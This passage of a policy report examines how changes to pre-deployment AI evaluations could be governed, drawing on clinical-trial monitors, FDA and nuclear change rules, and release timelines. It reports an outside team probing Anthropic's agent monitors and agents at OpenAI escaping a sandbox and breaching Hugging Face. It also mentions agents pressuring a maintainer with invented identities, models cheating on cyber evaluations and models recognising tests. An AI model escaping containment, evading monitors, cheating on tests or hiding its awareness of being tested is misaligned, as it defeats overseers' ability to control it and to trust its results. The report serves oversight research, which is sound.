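Most of this would work for an AI test with little change. The rule about strong views would exclude anyone who had publicly called the developer reckless or dismissed the risks. An open session would let the developer's engineers explain how their model uses its tools without learning its scores.

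### Why the committee does not redesign the trial

A committee that sees patients being harmed can recommend a lower dose, a warning to participants or an end to the trial. It has much less power over the rest of the design. The FDA's 2024 draft recommends that the charter bar the committee from any role in redesigning a trial after it has reviewed unblinded results, meaning results broken down by treatment group.

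Suppose someone proposes changing the main outcome of a heart drug trial from heart attacks to hospital admissions. There may be a good reason, such as a new test that has changed how doctors diagnose heart attacks. But a person who knows that the drug is doing better on admissions cannot put that knowledge aside, and the FDA warned in 2006 that this creates a bias that nobody can measure or correct afterwards. A sponsor that has not seen the results can respond to outside news without anyone suspecting that it chose the change to suit the results. The FDA therefore wants the sponsor, or a steering committee that runs the trial for it, to propose such changes. Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues (2008) raised a similar concern in *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, that the widening role of data monitoring committees could lead to recommendations that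 bias a trial.

The FDA treats trial results as unblinded even when the tables label the groups A and B, because a reader can see that one group is doing better. Code names would also fail to blind someone monitoring an AI evaluation who saw the model's scores, especially if only one model was being tested.

The exception is a trial whose plan states beforehand what changes to the design the results may lead to, such as dropping a dose that performs poorly. The committee may apply that plan, but it should not look through the results for other things to change.

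In a drug trial, the independent monitors know the results and the sponsor does not. In an AI test, the institute and the developer usually both know some of the results, so an outside monitor may be the only person who can still decide on a change without knowing them. Watching the runs for danger would reveal the results to that monitor, so one outsider should watch the runs and another should decide disputed changes.

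For the second job, the adjudication committee used in many medical trials is a better precedent than the data monitoring committee. It examines scans and laboratory results to decide whether, say, a reported heart attack meets the trial's definition, and its members do not know which treatment the patient received. In an AI test, a similar panel could decide whether a task was broken or whether a model had succeeded by exploiting a loophole. The panel would have to see the run to judge a loophole, but the institute could still withhold the total score and the number of successes the model needed to cross a threshold.

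A safety monitor should be free to recommend halting an evaluation regardless of which results she has seen. For example, knowing an AI agent's score should not prevent her from recommending a halt if the agent is attacking a third party's computer.

### What researchers know about these committees

There is much more evidence about how data monitoring committees are organised than about whether they make good decisions. *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC* (Snowdon, Elbourne and colleagues, 2015) explains that researchers seldom get to study these committees because they usually discuss unblinded results in confidence.

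An important exception was DAMOCLES, a British project on data monitoring. Grant, Altman and colleagues (2005) published its full report, *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*. The project combined literature reviews, surveys, case studies of data monitoring committees and interviews with experienced members. One survey went to 45 authors who had published trials in 2000. According to *Approaches to interim analysis of cancer randomised clinical trials*, DAMOCLES found that only about a quarter of the main trial reports mentioned a committee. In *A proposed charter for clinical trial data monitoring committees*, the DAMOCLES Study Group (2005) noted that the organisation of committees varied widely and that there was little guidance on how they should work. *Ethical and behavioral issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials* (2005) records that the project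 also recommended further study of how committees reach decisions.

Twenty years later, even the charters are hard to obtain. For *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (2025), Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues asked the researchers behind 18 published Covid-19 trials for their charters and received four. They eventually collected 13, including three disclosed in lawsuits, so the sample is small and probably unrepresentative.

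All 13 charters gave the committee a purely advisory role. Only three required the sponsor or the trial's leaders to respond by a set time, and only two covered disagreements between them and the committee. One of these called for an outside arbitrator, and the other let the committee disband but barred its members from publicly announcing what they had recommended. Most sponsors presumably follow the advice they get, or these gaps would have caused more trouble. Leaving the same gaps in an AI test would be unwise, because a launch date gives the developer a strong reason to ignore advice.

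The members are usually experts in fields other than monitoring. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* reports interviews with 22 members from Africa, the Americas, South Asia and the UK. One had received specific training, and most had learned on the job. Many described recruitment as somewhat exclusive. AI testing has fewer experienced people, so a monitor might well have to learn the role and the test software at the same time.

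These findings do not show whether trials with a committee reach more accurate conclusions than trials without one. The long use of such committees suggests that sponsors and regulators find them worthwhile, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison of results would be.

### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a developer let outsiders examine its internal systems on site. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's, and usually work in the company's offices.

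METR carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. The evaluator found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about, at least one of which would have been hard to spot without detailed knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed one problem less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

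The second followed an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when models in an internal test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI in July and August to investigate the agents' behaviour. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. OpenAI agreed to two more visits so they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report.

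The evaluators had less access than an employee would. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. That analysis cost about $400,000 in model usage fees. The evaluators estimated that around 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

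Neither team approved changes to a test plan. METR was testing a company's safeguards in the first case and helping to reconstruct an incident in the second. These pilots therefore cannot show how well an outsider would judge a change request, but they show how heavily an outsider depends on the host for facts. At OpenAI, the evaluators had to ask how the datasets they were analysing had been compiled, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. A monitor would be in the same position whenever one side held the logs. She should therefore have a right to see the original files for any disputed task, or to have a colleague who has already seen the results check them for her.

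Anthropic's quick repair shows that a developer can act on an outsider's finding well within a test window. Finding the problems took longer. One evaluator spent three weeks (15 working days, or three quarters of a 20-day window) and covered only part of one company's monitoring. The work at OpenAI took three times as long as planned. Reviewing a change request is usually a much smaller job. An engineer may need only an hour to confirm a wrong answer key, but could need several days to investigate a claim that a faulty harness lowered every score.

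### Who appoints, pays and publishes

According to the FDA, a committee is rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor, because the sponsor chooses its members, tells them what to do and pays them. The FDA also warns against defining independence so strictly that it excludes the most knowledgeable people, who have often worked with others in their field. In AI testing, a ban on anyone who had ever worked with a frontier developer would leave very few candidates.

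The parties to a joint evaluation plan can make their monitor somewhat more independent than a drug company can. They can choose her together, split her fee, and set the fee before the test so that it does not depend on her decisions. She would then have less reason to favour either side, but she might still hope that both would hire her again. That would make her a weak safeguard when both sides want to drop an awkward test, a case in which requiring joint consent also fails.

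The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has set minimum conditions for embedded assessments. As Charnock and colleagues report them, evaluators should have full editorial control over their findings, and should disclose and manage conflicts of interest. They should also avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and payments or other rewards that depend on the outcome. Early access to the developer's next model can be such a reward. A monitor from an organisation with no plans to test the developer's models would avoid this problem, but might know less about such tests.

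Charnock and colleagues also suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take a job with the developer or one of its competitors. US law similarly requires certain senior bank examiners to wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

The right to publish matters more for an advisory monitor than for one who can enforce her decisions. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. In their report, the evaluators described their limited access and the significance of the redactions, which helped readers, but readers still could not see the missing material. METR had more freedom in its broader *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied nonpublic information without requiring approval of the text, but it still left out some supporting context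 without marking each omission.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a narrower right, under which developers could remove material that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or owned by third parties, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could still cover a great deal. Reporting is easier for a monitor of plan changes, because she can usually explain a decision without revealing how the model works. The plan could let her publish the number of requests, her decision on each and a short reason, and give neither side a veto. If a detail would help an attacker, she could describe it in general terms.

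Someone also has to be able to end the engagement. Charnock and colleagues discuss clauses that let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. This might persuade more developers to take part, but it also lets them keep unfavorable findings from the public. Such a clause would also let a developer dismiss a monitor after an unwelcome decision. The FDA recommends that a committee's charter cover removing members and disbanding the committee, with the reasons disclosed to the agency. Developers and institutes have no equivalent agency to notify, so they could require both sides to agree to any dismissal and to give its date and reason in the final report.

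Public funding would make monitors less dependent on developers but would tie them to government. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres assess the government's AI standards. It argues that these centres would not rely on developers' money, because their agreements with their sponsoring agencies restrict outside work. However, they would be checking agencies they already work with, so they would be more credible judges of a developer's request than of a government's.

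A monitor's formal position does not guarantee independence either. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026, described a recent request for officials at CAISSI, the US testing centre, to report informally to a White House office. According to the report, the arrangement had raised concerns about the independence of the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department. The report is not evidence that the White House changed a test or its results. But an informal reporting line may not appear in any contract, so a monitor's declaration of interests should include the people she answers to in practice. CAISSI would also be a poor choice to settle a dispute between an American developer and AISI, because the White House had recently tried to decide which of the two institutes tested new models first.

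### Advice or a binding decision

A monitor's advice works in a drug trial because one party can act on it alone. *A cohort examination to establish reporting of the remit and function* explains that in Britain, the data monitoring committee typically advises a trial steering committee with executive powers. The FDA can also ask for the monitoring committee's records after a trial, so a sponsor that ignored a warning might have to explain why. Under a joint evaluation plan, two parties must agree, so if the developer accepts the monitor's advice and the institute rejects it, they are still deadlocked.

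A monitor whose decision binds both sides would end the deadlock but let more bad changes through. If each side independently accepts 80 percent of sound changes and 20 percent of bad ones, requiring both to consent passes 64 percent of the sound changes and 4 percent of the bad ones. If an equally accurate monitor decides whenever the two sides disagree, those figures rise to about 90 percent and 10 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and a monitor who gets most of her information from one side would add less. But they suggest using a binding monitor where refusing a good change does the most harm, as with a broken task, and not where a bad change could reverse the conclusion, as with a threshold.

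Developers would probably resist wider binding powers. Few companies would let an outsider order them to hand over a version of their model without safeguards or to postpone a launch. The monitor would also need protection from lawsuits, because a decision that delayed a major release could be very expensive. Eckstein and colleagues examined 13 trial charters and found only one that expressly mentioned that the sponsor would cover committee members' legal liability, and those committees only gave advice.

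It therefore seems best to make the monitor's decision binding on narrow questions of fact, such as whether a task has a valid solution or whether a run crashed for reasons unrelated to the model. She should only advise on access, dates and new checkpoints. The plan should give both sides a short deadline for responding to her advice, and require either side to publish its reasons if it rejects it. Most of the trial charters set no deadline for responding, which would be a serious gap in a test that lasts 20 days.

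### A monitor for a test of a few weeks

The FDA says that convening a committee for a short trial, with quick enrolment and brief follow-up, "may be impractical and of little value". Where safety still requires oversight, it suggests planned pauses, or one or more independent monitors who can work faster than a committee. Pauses would use up an AI test window. A single monitor with a named deputy is more practical, because one person can read a request the same day without finding a time that suits five people.

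The parties could appoint a new monitor for each test or keep one on call. Appointing a new one lets them pick a specialist, such as a biologist for a test of biological risks, and gives the monitor less time to grow close to either side. But each time they have to find someone, check for conflicts of interest, sign a contract and arrange secure access. If they start only when the first dispute arises, they may still be negotiating the contract when the findings are due.

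An on-call monitor has already signed her agreement and knows how the harness works. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue for keeping evaluators at a developer continuously, because they would already know its systems and could investigate an incident sooner. Their paper also acknowledges that qualified evaluators are scarce and that long contact with a developer can weaken their independence. An on-call monitor would have little to do at an institute that tested one model a year, but could be worth her cost at one that tested a new model every month.

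A small pool of monitors shared by several developers and institutes would combine some of these advantages. Before each test, the parties would name a monitor and a deputy from it, and the monitor would practise on an older model whose results were already public. No one would serve on successive tests for the same developer. Sharing would also spread the cost and make each monitor less dependent on any one company, though the developers and institutes would first have to agree on standard terms.

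The evaluators whom developers have promised to host could help in a different role. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting a team with ongoing access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. People with that much access may well learn the developer's internal test results, so they would be poor judges of a disputed threshold. But they could check facts that an outside monitor would have to take on trust, such as whether the developer's engineers had seen a score before asking to change the test that produced it.

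## Pre-agreed decision rules: how regulators write them and what they cover

With pre-agreed decision rules, both sides decide before the test starts how the plan will change if a listed event occurs, instead of having a board or monitor judge each change request during the test. When the event occurs, nobody has to call a meeting or choose the change after seeing the results. However, it is hard to describe a future event in words that both sides will interpret the same way. American regulators have tried such rules for medical devices, nuclear plants and drug trials, and two of the rules have led to public disputes.

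### Approving a change before anyone makes it

Companies that sell AI medical devices often want to update the software later, for instance by retraining it on new data. A significant update can require a new application to the FDA. To avoid a series of these, a company can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that such a plan contain three parts:

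- a description of the modifications the company intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once it authorises both, the company can make the modifications described in the plan without a new application for each (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

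Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours on scans. It might tell the FDA that it plans to retrain the software on images from a new type of scanner, and commit to releasing the update only if the updated software finds at least as many tumours as before on a fixed set of test images. The FDA would approve that check along with the change, so the company could not substitute an easier one later.

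The parties to an evaluation plan could easily forget to specify the methods for making a change. A clause such as "the institute may replace a task that has become too easy" describes a modification, but it lets the institute choose a replacement that suits the results. The plan should name the replacement, or at least the check it has to pass. An impact assessment would also help, because the parties would have to write down which findings the change could affect, such as a comparison with earlier models.

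The FDA's guidance describes what a good plan contains. It is not evidence that devices updated under such plans have stayed safe.

### A nuclear plant that judges its own changes

Section 50.59 of the US nuclear regulations lets the operator of a plant make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator needs approval if a change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria. In short, the operator must ask first if the change would:

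- make an accident, or a malfunction of important equipment, more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of either more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
- depart from the approved method of analysing the plant's safety.

The operator must keep a written evaluation of why any change it makes alone did not need approval, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. A testing institute whose findings are due in four weeks would need to hear about changes much sooner.

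The criterion about methods is the closest to AI testing. An operator may change part of its method without approval only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", where conservative means erring towards showing more danger. In a test for dangerous abilities, the institute could likewise adjust the harness without approval as long as scores stayed about the same or rose for a legitimate reason. It could check this by running an older model with both versions of the harness.

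*Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), an NRC guide for inspectors, requires operators to assess each change separately unless the changes depend on each other, so they cannot use a cautious change to offset a risky one. Operators must also satisfy each criterion on its own, so they cannot justify making an accident more likely by making it less severe. Without a similar rule, an AI developer could offer a larger token budget in exchange for a shorter list of tasks and claim that the two changes together are neutral.

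The guide also explains that an increase in the frequency of accidents is "more than minimal" if it is discernible and can be attributed to the change. For radiation doses, the guide gives a numerical allowance. The operator still makes the initial judgement, and at the San Onofre plant in California that judgement became the subject of a long dispute.

Southern California Edison used section 50.59 to replace the steam generators at two San Onofre reactors, starting in 2009 and 2010, without prior approval. One of the new generators leaked in 2012. Both reactors had premature wear, which the NRC blamed on vibration caused by design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. The plant closed permanently in 2013. The environmental group Friends of the Earth had argued in a petition that Edison broke the rule by not seeking a licence amendment,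 according to the NRC's later summary of the petition.

The agency's own reviewers reached different conclusions. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined how the NRC had supervised the replacement. Utility Dive reported that a former NRC official told its investigators that an amendment review might have uncovered the flaw. But NRC (2015) concluded from a separate review that section 50.59 was an appropriate process for replacing large components such as steam generators.

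Nobody can know whether a fuller review would have caught the problem, but the process was weak because the company that stood to save time and money also decided whether it had to ask for approval. In a joint evaluation plan, the side that benefits from a change should not be the only one to decide whether the rule allows it.

### An agreement that one side could reopen alone

The closest regulatory precedent for a joint evaluation plan is the special protocol assessment, in which a drug company asks the FDA to agree on the design and size of a planned trial. Trials that have already begun do not qualify. According to FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), the agreement covers critical elements such as who may enter the trial, the doses, the planned analyses and the endpoints (the outcomes used to judge whether the drug works). It does not cover every detail, and it does not guarantee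 approval even if the trial goes as planned.

After the trial begins, US law allows changes in only two ways. The company and the FDA can agree on them in writing, or the director of the responsible FDA division, but not the company, can determine that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged.

In 2013 the FDA used this exception against Amarin, whose trial had already succeeded on the agreed terms. The trial, called ANCHOR, tested Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug, in people who were taking statins and had raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Its endpoint was a change in triglyceride levels, and Amarin announced in 2011 that the drug had met it. Based on ANCHOR, the company asked the FDA to approve Vascepa for a much larger group of patients. NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel* (2013) reported that an advisory panel declined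 to support this request on October 16, 2013.

About two weeks later, the FDA revoked the agreement. It no longer accepted lower triglycerides as proof that a drug reduces cardiovascular risk in these patients, according to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013). The new scientific issue came from three outside trials, ACCORD-Lipid, AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE. According to Amarin, the FDA thought their results did not support the idea that lowering triglycerides prevents cardiovascular events in people on statins.

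Amarin repeatedly appealed and lost. The FDA's Office of New Drugs refused one appeal on procedural grounds, according to FDAnews' *FDA Rejects Amarin’s Appeal on Vascepa ANCHOR SPA*. In January 2014, Amarin (2014) announced that the division that had revoked the agreement would not reinstate it. BioCentury's *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update* describes two further refusals, the last by the Office of New Drugs.

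The agreement constrained the FDA, which had to identify a new scientific issue before it could change its mind. But FDA officials decided whether their own reason was good enough, and other FDA officials heard the appeals. The decision was also not results-blind, because the officials already knew that the trial had met its endpoint.

Still, the FDA had a serious argument that it could hardly approve a drug for reducing heart risk based on a measure it no longer believed predicted heart risk. The evidence came from trials other than ANCHOR, which makes it less likely that officials invented a reason to escape an unwelcome result. An institute would be in a similar position if new research showed, halfway through a test, that its tasks did not measure the ability in question, and it should be able to say so. But someone outside both the institute and the developer should judge whether the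 issue is new and substantial, and the report should still give the result under the original plan.

The FDA rarely revokes these agreements. CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments* puts revocations at fewer than 1 percent of more than 1,000 agreements since 1997. That figure may overstate how firmly the agreements bind the FDA, which has no reason to revoke one when the trial fails or the science stays the same. A more useful figure would be how often the FDA has kept to an agreement after its scientists came to doubt it. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* argues that each revocation makes the agreements less valuable, particularly when a study is complete or nearly so. An AI developer that saw a testing institute abandon an agreed plan in this way might likewise be less willing to sign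 another.

### Rules that AI researchers have tried

Regulators' rules apply to products and trials that last for years. Two recent projects applied pre-agreed rules directly to AI models over much shorter periods.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* studies what happens when someone adjusts prompts and settings until a model produces the desired finding. It uses two tasks on which any such finding would be false. In one, models judge whether peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were AI-written. In the other, models compare people's food diaries for two consecutive days, where the second day was lower in calories about half the time. The paper tests 11 combinations of prompts and settings, and counts a false finding if a model labels at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written or chooses the second day at least 53 percent of the time.

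They then checked whether a combination that produced a false finding on one model would do so again on the next model released. The false finding did not recur in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73 percent for each. In the preregistered part of the study, 6 of 7 false findings disappeared on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards. Even when the researchers imitated someone who picks the most promising combination, at least 60 percent of the false findings disappeared.

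Chance could account for much of the diary result. A model that answered 100 such questions by flipping a coin would have about a 31 percent chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times. A false finding would therefore disappear on the next model in about 69 percent of cases, which is close to the observed rate. The case for committing in advance still holds, because four of the six later models gave a false finding under at least one combination, and anyone free to keep trying combinations could have found one.

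The researchers describe the wait for a new model, a median of about ten days, as the drawback of their method. An institute can avoid this wait because it is already about to test a new model. It can settle its rules using older models before the developer hands over the checkpoint. However, this gives weaker protection than in the study because the developer already has the new model.

AISI's tool optstop applies a rule to a narrower question, which is when a test has run for long enough. Testers usually repeat every task a fixed number of times, even if the result is clear early on. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, sets out two criteria for stopping sooner:

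- The estimate is precise enough. The software calculates a credible interval, a range that probably contains the model's true score, and stops when the range is narrower than a width the testers chose beforehand. A width of 5 percentage points means that the estimate is precise to within 2.5 points either way, at a default probability of 97 percent.
- The estimate is stable. The interval has almost stopped narrowing, so more runs would add little.

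If the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, the software treats the interval as five times wider than it is. This delays stopping, because the purpose of testing for a dangerous ability may be to find a single rare success.

Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings that combined three types of scoring with low, medium and high performance. He let all of the roughly 2,000 planned runs in each setting finish and noted where the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the runs and changed no score by more than 2.2 points on a 100-point scale. All nine settings used much the same design, so the savings could be smaller elsewhere. They would certainly be smaller in a test with a few long attempts. For example, three successes in ten attempts at "The Last Ones" leave an interval more than 50 points wide, which is too wide to justify stopping early.

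The precision criterion suits a joint plan because it does not depend on whether the score is above or below the danger threshold. If the parties agreed to stop as soon as the model scored below the threshold, a short run of unlucky failures could end the test. The stability criterion can end a test while the interval is still wide, so the institute should report the final width. Testers also have to present the tasks in random order, which is off by default in AISI's testing software. Otherwise, a block of easy tasks at the start could produce a high and misleadingly precise score.

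According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool records every decision to stop and the reason for it. A developer could therefore check afterwards that the institute had followed the rule.

### The parts of a usable rule

A rule in an evaluation plan needs five parts:

- The trigger is the event that brings the rule into effect. "A substantial scientific issue" is a poor trigger because people have to argue about whether one exists. A number of failed runs is better because both sides can count them.
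- The measurement settles who checks for the trigger, when, and with what data.
- The permitted action is the exact change that follows, such as a switch to a named replacement task.
- The limit states what the rule does not allow and how often anyone may use it.
- The notice settles who must hear about the change and how soon, and requires an entry in the change log.

The table applies this structure to four events that have already disrupted AI tests. All the numbers are illustrative.

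| | Test too easy | New checkpoint | Harness fault | Signs that the model recognises the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model succeeds in at least 95 percent of attempts | The developer plans to release a different version from the one under test | A run crashes before it has a score, or a task's reference solution fails | The model mentions being tested in at least 5 of 50 runs |
| Measurement | The institute counts successes after removing runs in which the model cheated | The institute repeats three tests named in the plan, with ten attempts at each | An engineer who has not seen the scores reproduces the fault | Two reviewers read 50 randomly chosen runs |
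| Permitted action | The institute runs the next test on a list of harder ones | If any result differs by three or more successes, the institute repeats all tests of that ability | The institute repairs the fault and repeats every affected run once | The institute runs a more realistic version that it prepared beforehand |
| Limit | One extra test, lasting up to three days; the original score stays in the report | One new version per test window; the board handles any others | No change to scoring, thresholds or token limits; the board decides if the fault affects over 10 percent of runs | Nobody removes or adjusts the original score |
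| Notice | The developer hears the same day | The developer gives two working days' warning and lists what it changed | The institute logs the fault before repeating any runs | The developer learns the count at once, but not what gave the test away until the findings are final |

The rule for easy tests protects the original score because the model will probably do worse on the harder test, and a developer could otherwise present that lower score as the main result. Reviewers have to remove illegitimate successes first, since AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The same-day notice reveals a result, so the developer's later requests about that test are not results-blind.

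Ten attempts per test are too few to show reliably whether a new checkpoint's success rate has changed. If the true rate stayed at 30 percent, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about 22 percent of the time, and the institute would repeat tests unnecessarily. If the true rate doubled to 60 percent, the rule would trigger repeat tests only about 60 percent of the time. More attempts would reduce both errors but take longer. The rule should therefore guarantee a minimum amount of retesting, and the board should be able to add tests after reading the developer's list of changes.

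The harness rule is based on the preregistration study, where researchers retried each invalid answer once with identical settings and excluded it if it failed again. They also agreed to discard a model's results if more than half its answers were invalid. An evaluation plan should be stricter, because a missing result may concern the ability that people are worried about. If the reference solution fails, the affected runs include those in which the model succeeded.

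Since test awareness can push behaviour in either direction, the last rule leaves the score unchanged and adds a second version for comparison. Its trigger is the weakest of the four, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, yet both models could tell a test from real use when asked.

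### Where rules run out

Nobody can write a rule for every event. Before July 2026, probably nobody would have proposed a clause about agents that invent identities to put pressure on a software maintainer. The parties could add a catch-all for "any other serious problem", but whoever invoked it would have almost as much discretion as the FDA had over Amarin. It is safer if invoking the clause only refers the problem to someone else for a decision. Under Section 50.59, for example, an operator whose change meets one of the criteria has to apply to the NRC. In an AI test, an event outside the rules would go to the board or the monitor.

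Either side may also be able to set off or avoid a trigger deliberately. A developer could use up the institute's remaining days by submitting a slightly altered checkpoint late in the test, so the sample rule allows only one. It could also train a model not to mention that it suspects a test. An institute that chose which runs to read could favor those in which the model says it suspects a test, so the runs have to be chosen at random.

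It is harder to prevent small changes from adding up to a large one. Under section 50.59, an operator compares each new change with the safety report as already amended by earlier changes, so this could happen even if each change is minimal. If a rule let someone cut the token limit by 5 percent at a time, ten cuts would leave about 60 percent of the original limit. Each rule should therefore limit the total change from the plan the parties signed.

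Even a clear trigger can lead to disagreement. Two reviewers may differ over whether a model's remark about "this exercise" refers to a test, and a developer may insist that a new version differs only in its formatting. The parties can settle most of these disputes in advance with a presumption. If the action a trigger calls for only adds evidence, as an extra test does, they should treat the trigger as met. If the action would remove evidence or weaken the test, they should treat the trigger as not met until the board or a monitor decides. A mistake would then usually waste a few days of work rather than lose a finding. The presumption would need a cap on extra days, or an institute could use doubtful triggers to prolong the test.

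Rules can also go out of date. The FDA's draft guidance on change control plans covered only machine learning, but the final version covers AI-enabled software more broadly (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). In July 2026 the NRC proposed two amendments to section 50.59 (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The first would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that a change has no more than a minimal effect. The second would let them change some methods of analysis without approval if they followed an acceptable programme for validating those methods. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC objects that under the current rule an operator may need a licence amendment simply because a better tool departs from the method in its safety report.

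The NRC last rewrote section 50.59 as a whole in 1999. AI testers need to revise their rules more often, because a 95 percent trigger or a token limit that suits one model may be useless for the next. Each set of rules should expire with the test it was written for. Before signing the next plan, the institute could apply the old rules to the logs of its last few tests and see how often each would have taken effect. A rule that would have applied to every recent model should become part of the basic plan, and one that would have missed a known fault needs a different trigger. AISI recommends a similar approach for optstop. Testers can try it on a finished evaluation, then run it in the background of a new one, and only then let it stop a test.

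## Time limits: evidence from review deadlines and release schedules

A change procedure is useful only if it produces a decision before the institute's findings are due. The time available for that decision depends on how often developers release new models and how long outside testers have with each one.

### How often flagship models come out

Launch dates for Anthropic's models come from its *Release notes*. Dates for OpenAI's models come from its *Model Release Notes* and four of its system cards: *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The table leaves out smaller and cheaper models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.

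| Anthropic model | Date | Days since the last | OpenAI model | Date | Days since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 24, 2025 | – | GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 5, 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 16, 2026 | 70 | GPT-5.4 | Mar 5, 2026 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 | GPT-5.5 | Apr 23, 2026 | 49 |
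| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 9, 2026 | 12 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 9, 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 24, 2026 | 45 | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 3, 2026 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 1, 2026 | 39 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 17, 2026 | 75 |

The median gap between flagship models was about six weeks at Anthropic and eight weeks at OpenAI. A test of 20 working days takes four weeks, so it would fill between half and two thirds of that gap.

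An institute that tests both companies' models has even less time to spare. Thirteen of these models came out between November 24 and September 3, two of them on the same day in February. The releases spanned about 40 weeks, or 44 including a four-week test before the first one. Thirteen four-week tests run one after another would have taken 52 weeks, so some would have overlapped, and the same few engineers might have had to answer change requests about two models at once.

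Frequent releases make it easier to refuse some requests for changes. If a change would improve the test but is not urgent, the parties can put it in the plan for the next model, which is probably only weeks away.

### How long outside testers have

Most outside tests with a published length took much less than four weeks. The first eight rows below come from miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which draws on system cards and METR's reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and advises readers to check the originals. The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

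| Model | Release | Outside tester | Length of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
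| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days |

None of these tests lasted 20 working days, the period the EU Code gives as an example and the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary for substantially novel systems. The closest was probably the test of GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release. But these are only the tests with published lengths. METR (2026), for example, lists the kinds of access it had to GPT-5.6 Sol but not how long the test took.

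A short window can prevent a test altogether. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and a second on January 26, with the launch due on February 5. It decided not to do a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, handled a change within its testing period. It gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra on Monday, October 26, and delivered preliminary findings that Friday. One test consisted of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early variant refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on November 6, and an updated variant without the filters refused every request. SecureBio delivered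 its final report on November 13, so it had five working days to test the new configurations.

### What deadlines do to reviewers

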